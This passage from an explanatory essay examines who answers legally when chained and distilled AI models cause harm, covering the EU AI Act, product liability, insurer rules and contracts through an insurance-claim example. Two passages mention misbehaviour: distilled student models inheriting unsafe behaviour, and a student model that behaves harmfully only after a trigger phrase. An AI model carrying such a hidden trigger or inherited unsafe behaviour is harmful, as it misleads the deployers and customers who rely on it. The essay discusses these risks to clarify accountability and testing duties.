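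Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, including models. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a health insurer that builds a pricing system on a downloaded open-weight model needs an agreement with a developer it may never have contacted. The model's licence might serve as that agreement, but standard licences rarely promise technical help.

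### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or security.

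The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Computation for large language models is roughly:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. If the insurer's student began as a model with seven billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

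If the insurer didn't know and couldn't estimate the original figure, it would instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The student would be far below either threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, their duties cover only the modification, unless the original model has systemic risk.

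The insurer avoids a model provider's duties because its modification is so small, and perhaps also because a model that can only sort claims is too narrow to count as general-purpose. Keeping the student in-house would not by itself exempt the insurer, because the guidelines treat a general-purpose model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights.

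The computation threshold is a poor guide to safety. In the distillation experiments, student models picked up unsafe behavior from as few as several hundred examples, and training on so few takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. A company far below the threshold still needs to test its derivative models.

### The legal status of a student model

The guidelines don't directly state whether a student trained on another company's model is a modification of that model. Their method for counting computation suggests that it isn't. If a developer starts from an existing model's parameters, the computation that produced them counts towards the new model's total. If the developer only trains on a teacher's answers, the computation used to train the teacher doesn't count. This table gives the most likely reading:

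| How somebody makes the student | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A provider distils its own model | Usually part of the same model, so the provider's existing duties continue |
| Another company fine-tunes an existing small model on the teacher's answers | A modification of the small model |
| Another company trains a student from scratch on the teacher's answers | A new model |
| Another company continues training a copy of the teacher | A modification of the teacher |

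It is unclear whether a student model that a provider distills from its own model counts as a new model. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. They treat a provider's later work on a model, starting from its first large training run, as part of that model. If the student had its own large training run, there would be a good argument for calling it a new model.

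The distinction matters most for powerful teachers. Suppose a provider used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with systemic risk. If another company used 2 × 10²⁵ more to train a copy further, it would exceed the one-third threshold, and the European Commission would presume that the result also had systemic risk. A student trained with 10²⁴ operations in total, including those needed to generate the teacher's private answers, would fall below the 10²⁵ level at which that presumption normally starts, even if it had learned many of the teacher's dangerous skills.

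The European Commission can still place such a student in the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities, but someone would first have to discover them. The guidelines are not binding. They indicate how the Commission will use the enforcement powers it has had since August 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do not apply to liability for harm, which other laws cover.

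Supervision may also be split among authorities. Under the European Union's amendments, its AI Office supervises most systems that a company or group has built on its own general-purpose model. The European Commission oversees the model providers. National authorities generally supervise companies that, like the insurer, combine models from others. There may be no single authority with information about the whole chain.

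### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Member states must write the rules into national law.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The customer therefore couldn't use it to recover the money the insurer wrongly refused to pay. She would rely on her policy instead.

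If her father became ill because the assistant left out the line about his oxygen machine, the harm would be of a kind the directive covers. But the family would need to show that the software was at fault, rather than the insurer's service as a whole, and that a proper reply would have prevented the illness. The case would be difficult because the burst pipe caused the power cut.

If the family did succeed, several companies might be liable. The directive covers the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component. A company that builds software for its own use can count as a maker, and so can someone who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available. When several parties are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and they then divide the cost among themselves.

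A component's maker has a defence if the fault came from the design of the larger product. In the burst-pipe claim, the insurer's form had no field for anyone's health. The provider of the small model could reasonably argue that its model followed the instructions and that the insurer designed the form badly.

In such cases, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A trace of what each model did would help the company disprove this. This is a reason to keep some records for longer than the six months the AI Act requires.

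### Rules for banks and insurers

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers remain fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations when they buy technology services. For services that support critical functions, their contracts must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. If an insurer uses AI to handle claims, these rules may do more than the AI Act to define the insurer's responsibility.

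The best-known US guidance on models is a 2011 document from two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The supervisors asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, test them independently and monitor their results. Banks were to apply the same principles to models they bought, even when the vendor kept the details secret. They could ask the vendor for test results and compare the model's outputs with what happened.

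That guidance also told banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions. This advice fits chains of language models well, although it was written with credit and trading models in mind. Supervisors have been revising their approach since 2025, so a bank should check which guidance is in force and whether it covers generative AI.

American insurers answer mainly to state regulators. In 2023, those regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and more than 20 states have since issued their own versions. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for overseeing AI, including systems from outside suppliers. They also recommend contracts that allow audits and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators.

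Two state laws prevent companies from blaming the AI. Under a California law in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. In Utah, a company accused of breaking consumer protection law cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

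The California law is particularly relevant to companies with several models because it covers developers, modifiers and users. It stops all of them from blaming the software, but it leaves the court to decide how to divide responsibility among them. The parties would then need evidence of what each model received and returned.

### What contracts allow and who bears a loss

A company that trains one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation, needs the right to use those answers. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Adversarial distillation copies a model's abilities, often in breach of the provider's terms. Authorised distillation includes distillation within one company and from open models whose licences permit it.

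A provider can also give permission by contract, as OpenAI's agreement does for the insurer's claim classifier. Later selling the classifier to other insurers would break the agreement, even if the model hadn't changed. Staff therefore need to record which teacher model they used, which terms applied and what those terms allowed.

Managed services, such as the one Amazon introduced on its Bedrock platform in December 2024, offer another route. The customer supplies prompts, Amazon collects the teacher model's answers and uses them to train a student model, and the student runs on Amazon's service. This gives the customer permission for that use but doesn't guarantee that the student is as safe as its teacher.

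The European Commission's guidelines suggest that control over a model's parameters may affect who counts as having modified it, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. A customer who never holds the student model's parameters has a better argument that the service made the modification. The contract should still state who tests the student model and who must act if it fails. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends dealing with such questions in contracts because the AI Act leaves them partly open.

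Contracts also limit how much a company can recover. Business software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a faulty update leads the insurer to refuse 2,000 valid claims, and correcting each one costs €500 in staff time, interest and compensation, for a total of €1 million. If the insurer paid the provider €200,000 that year, it could recover at most a fifth of its loss under such a cap, and only if it proved that the provider had broken the contract. The loss excludes the claims themselves, because the insurer owed that money anyway.

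Proving a breach could be difficult because OpenAI's agreement makes the customer responsible for judging whether outputs are accurate. A wrong answer alone would probably not be enough. A promise to announce model changes in advance would be easier to enforce, because the insurer could show that the model had changed without notice.

The insurer could base its demands on the list in the amended Article 25, even though its claims assistant isn't high-risk. It could ask for documentation, details of known failures and access for testing, and add a requirement for notice of changes to models and safety filters. A large insurer might get these terms, but a small company that accepts a provider's standard contract online probably won't.

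### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a government decision, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Each may have done only a small part, and nobody may have intended the outcome. If people hold the whole group responsible, no individual may have to answer for the decision in practice.

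The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), since many people work on a program and it often includes parts from other companies. She also warned that people blame the computer for human mistakes. One of her proposals was strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm without proof of carelessness. The new product liability rules take much the same approach to software.

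Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, argue that AI services have changed the problem of accountability because the organisations behind an AI product keep exchanging data after its release, and each depends on services that others control. A company may know its direct suppliers but not their suppliers. The researchers call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon".

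That horizon is close in the burst-pipe claim, because the insurer may not know whether the provider's small model was distilled, and the provider doesn't know that a student model used its answer.

Routers and fallbacks make the problem harder because the organisations involved can change from one request to the next. A company could have a clear contract with every provider and still be unable to tell which one to approach about a particular mistake, so it also needs records of which providers handled each request.

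The people who designed the insurer's form, trained the student and approved the letter all contributed to the refusal, but that leaves open how much each should answer for. Thompson proposed judging each person by what they did and could have known. That works for discipline inside a company, but a customer needs one organisation that must respond, because she shouldn't have to investigate five teams and three suppliers before she can get her kitchen repaired.

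### The burst-pipe claim, party by party

| Party | What it must answer for | What limits its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | The refusal, the design of the assistant and the student model | It may recover some costs from suppliers |
| The provider of the small and frontier models | Its duties as a model provider and its promises in the contract | It did not design the form or decide the claim |
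| The developer of the model from which the student began | Its duties as a model provider, with possible open-source exemptions | It has no part in the insurer's training or use |
| The gateway's maker | Its contract and the security of its product | It does not judge claims |
| The claims handler | Doing the job with reasonable care | The insurer decides what the handler can see |

The insurer must reconsider the claim and pay it if the policy covers the damage. A software mistake is no defence, and the customer doesn't need to know how many models were involved. The insurer caused most of the error itself by designing the form, training the student model and letting the letter depend on a single label.

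Data protection law may also apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, including the right to have a person intervene. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. Article 22 might therefore still apply even if a claims handler routinely approves whatever follows from the label "gradual leak".

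If the assistant talked to customers directly, the AI Act would require the insurer to build it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty is already in force. According to Mayer Brown, the European Commission's guidance adds that an AI agent must disclose on whose behalf it acts.

The model provider has a much weaker connection to the refusal. Its small model produced a poor summary, writing "leak" instead of "burst", but language models are known to make such mistakes and the contract required the insurer to check for them. The provider's position would be worse if it had replaced the model without giving the notice it had promised, or had hidden a serious fault it knew about.

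The developer of the student's original model is even further removed from responsibility, because it may have published the model for free and the insurer's training changed how the model behaved. The gateway's maker would have more to answer for in a case like the LiteLLM breaches, where the product itself exposed customers' keys.

The claims handler is most likely to get the blame inside the company, because their name appears next to the approval. That would be unfair if the handler's screen left out the customer's email. An insurer could apply the AI Act's human oversight standard to its home claims too, although the Act doesn't require it.

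### Holding the deployer answerable for the whole

There is a strong case for making the deployer answer to customers for everything its models do together. It chose the models, connected them and decided what a person would check. It is also the only party that can examine the whole task. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The insurer could easily add a check that compares the letter with the customer's email, but a provider that never received both could not.

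In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, so the passenger did not have to find out who had supplied the chatbot.

The main objection to making deployers bear every loss is that they can't inspect the models they buy, because providers of closed models keep their training data and parameters secret. Providers would also have less reason to find and fix faults. Small deployers would be worst off, since they can't negotiate better terms or afford extensive tests.

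The objection is only partly convincing. A company doesn't need a model's parameters to test it on old claims, limit what it can do or have a person review refusals. Bank supervisors in 2011 did not accept a vendor's secrecy as a reason to skip testing. The insurer could have found the missing word "burst" without knowing how the small model worked.

But there are faults a deployer can't reasonably find. A student model may behave harmfully only after a certain phrase. A provider may weaken certain answers without telling customers, as Anthropic briefly did in June 2026. In such cases the provider has information the deployer lacks, so the provider should bear the loss.

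The fairest arrangement is for the deployer to answer to the customer for the whole result, then recover its costs from a provider that hid a fault or changed a model without notice. The customer deals with one organisation, and the provider still has a reason to be careful. At present, low liability caps in contracts leave most of the cost with the deployer. Higher caps for concealed faults and unannounced changes would correct that without making providers pay for every wrong answer. Small companies can't obtain such terms alone, so they would need regulators or industry groups to set them. The AI Act already allows the AI Office to publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers to high-risk systems, but the provision covers tools, services, components and processes and does not mention models.
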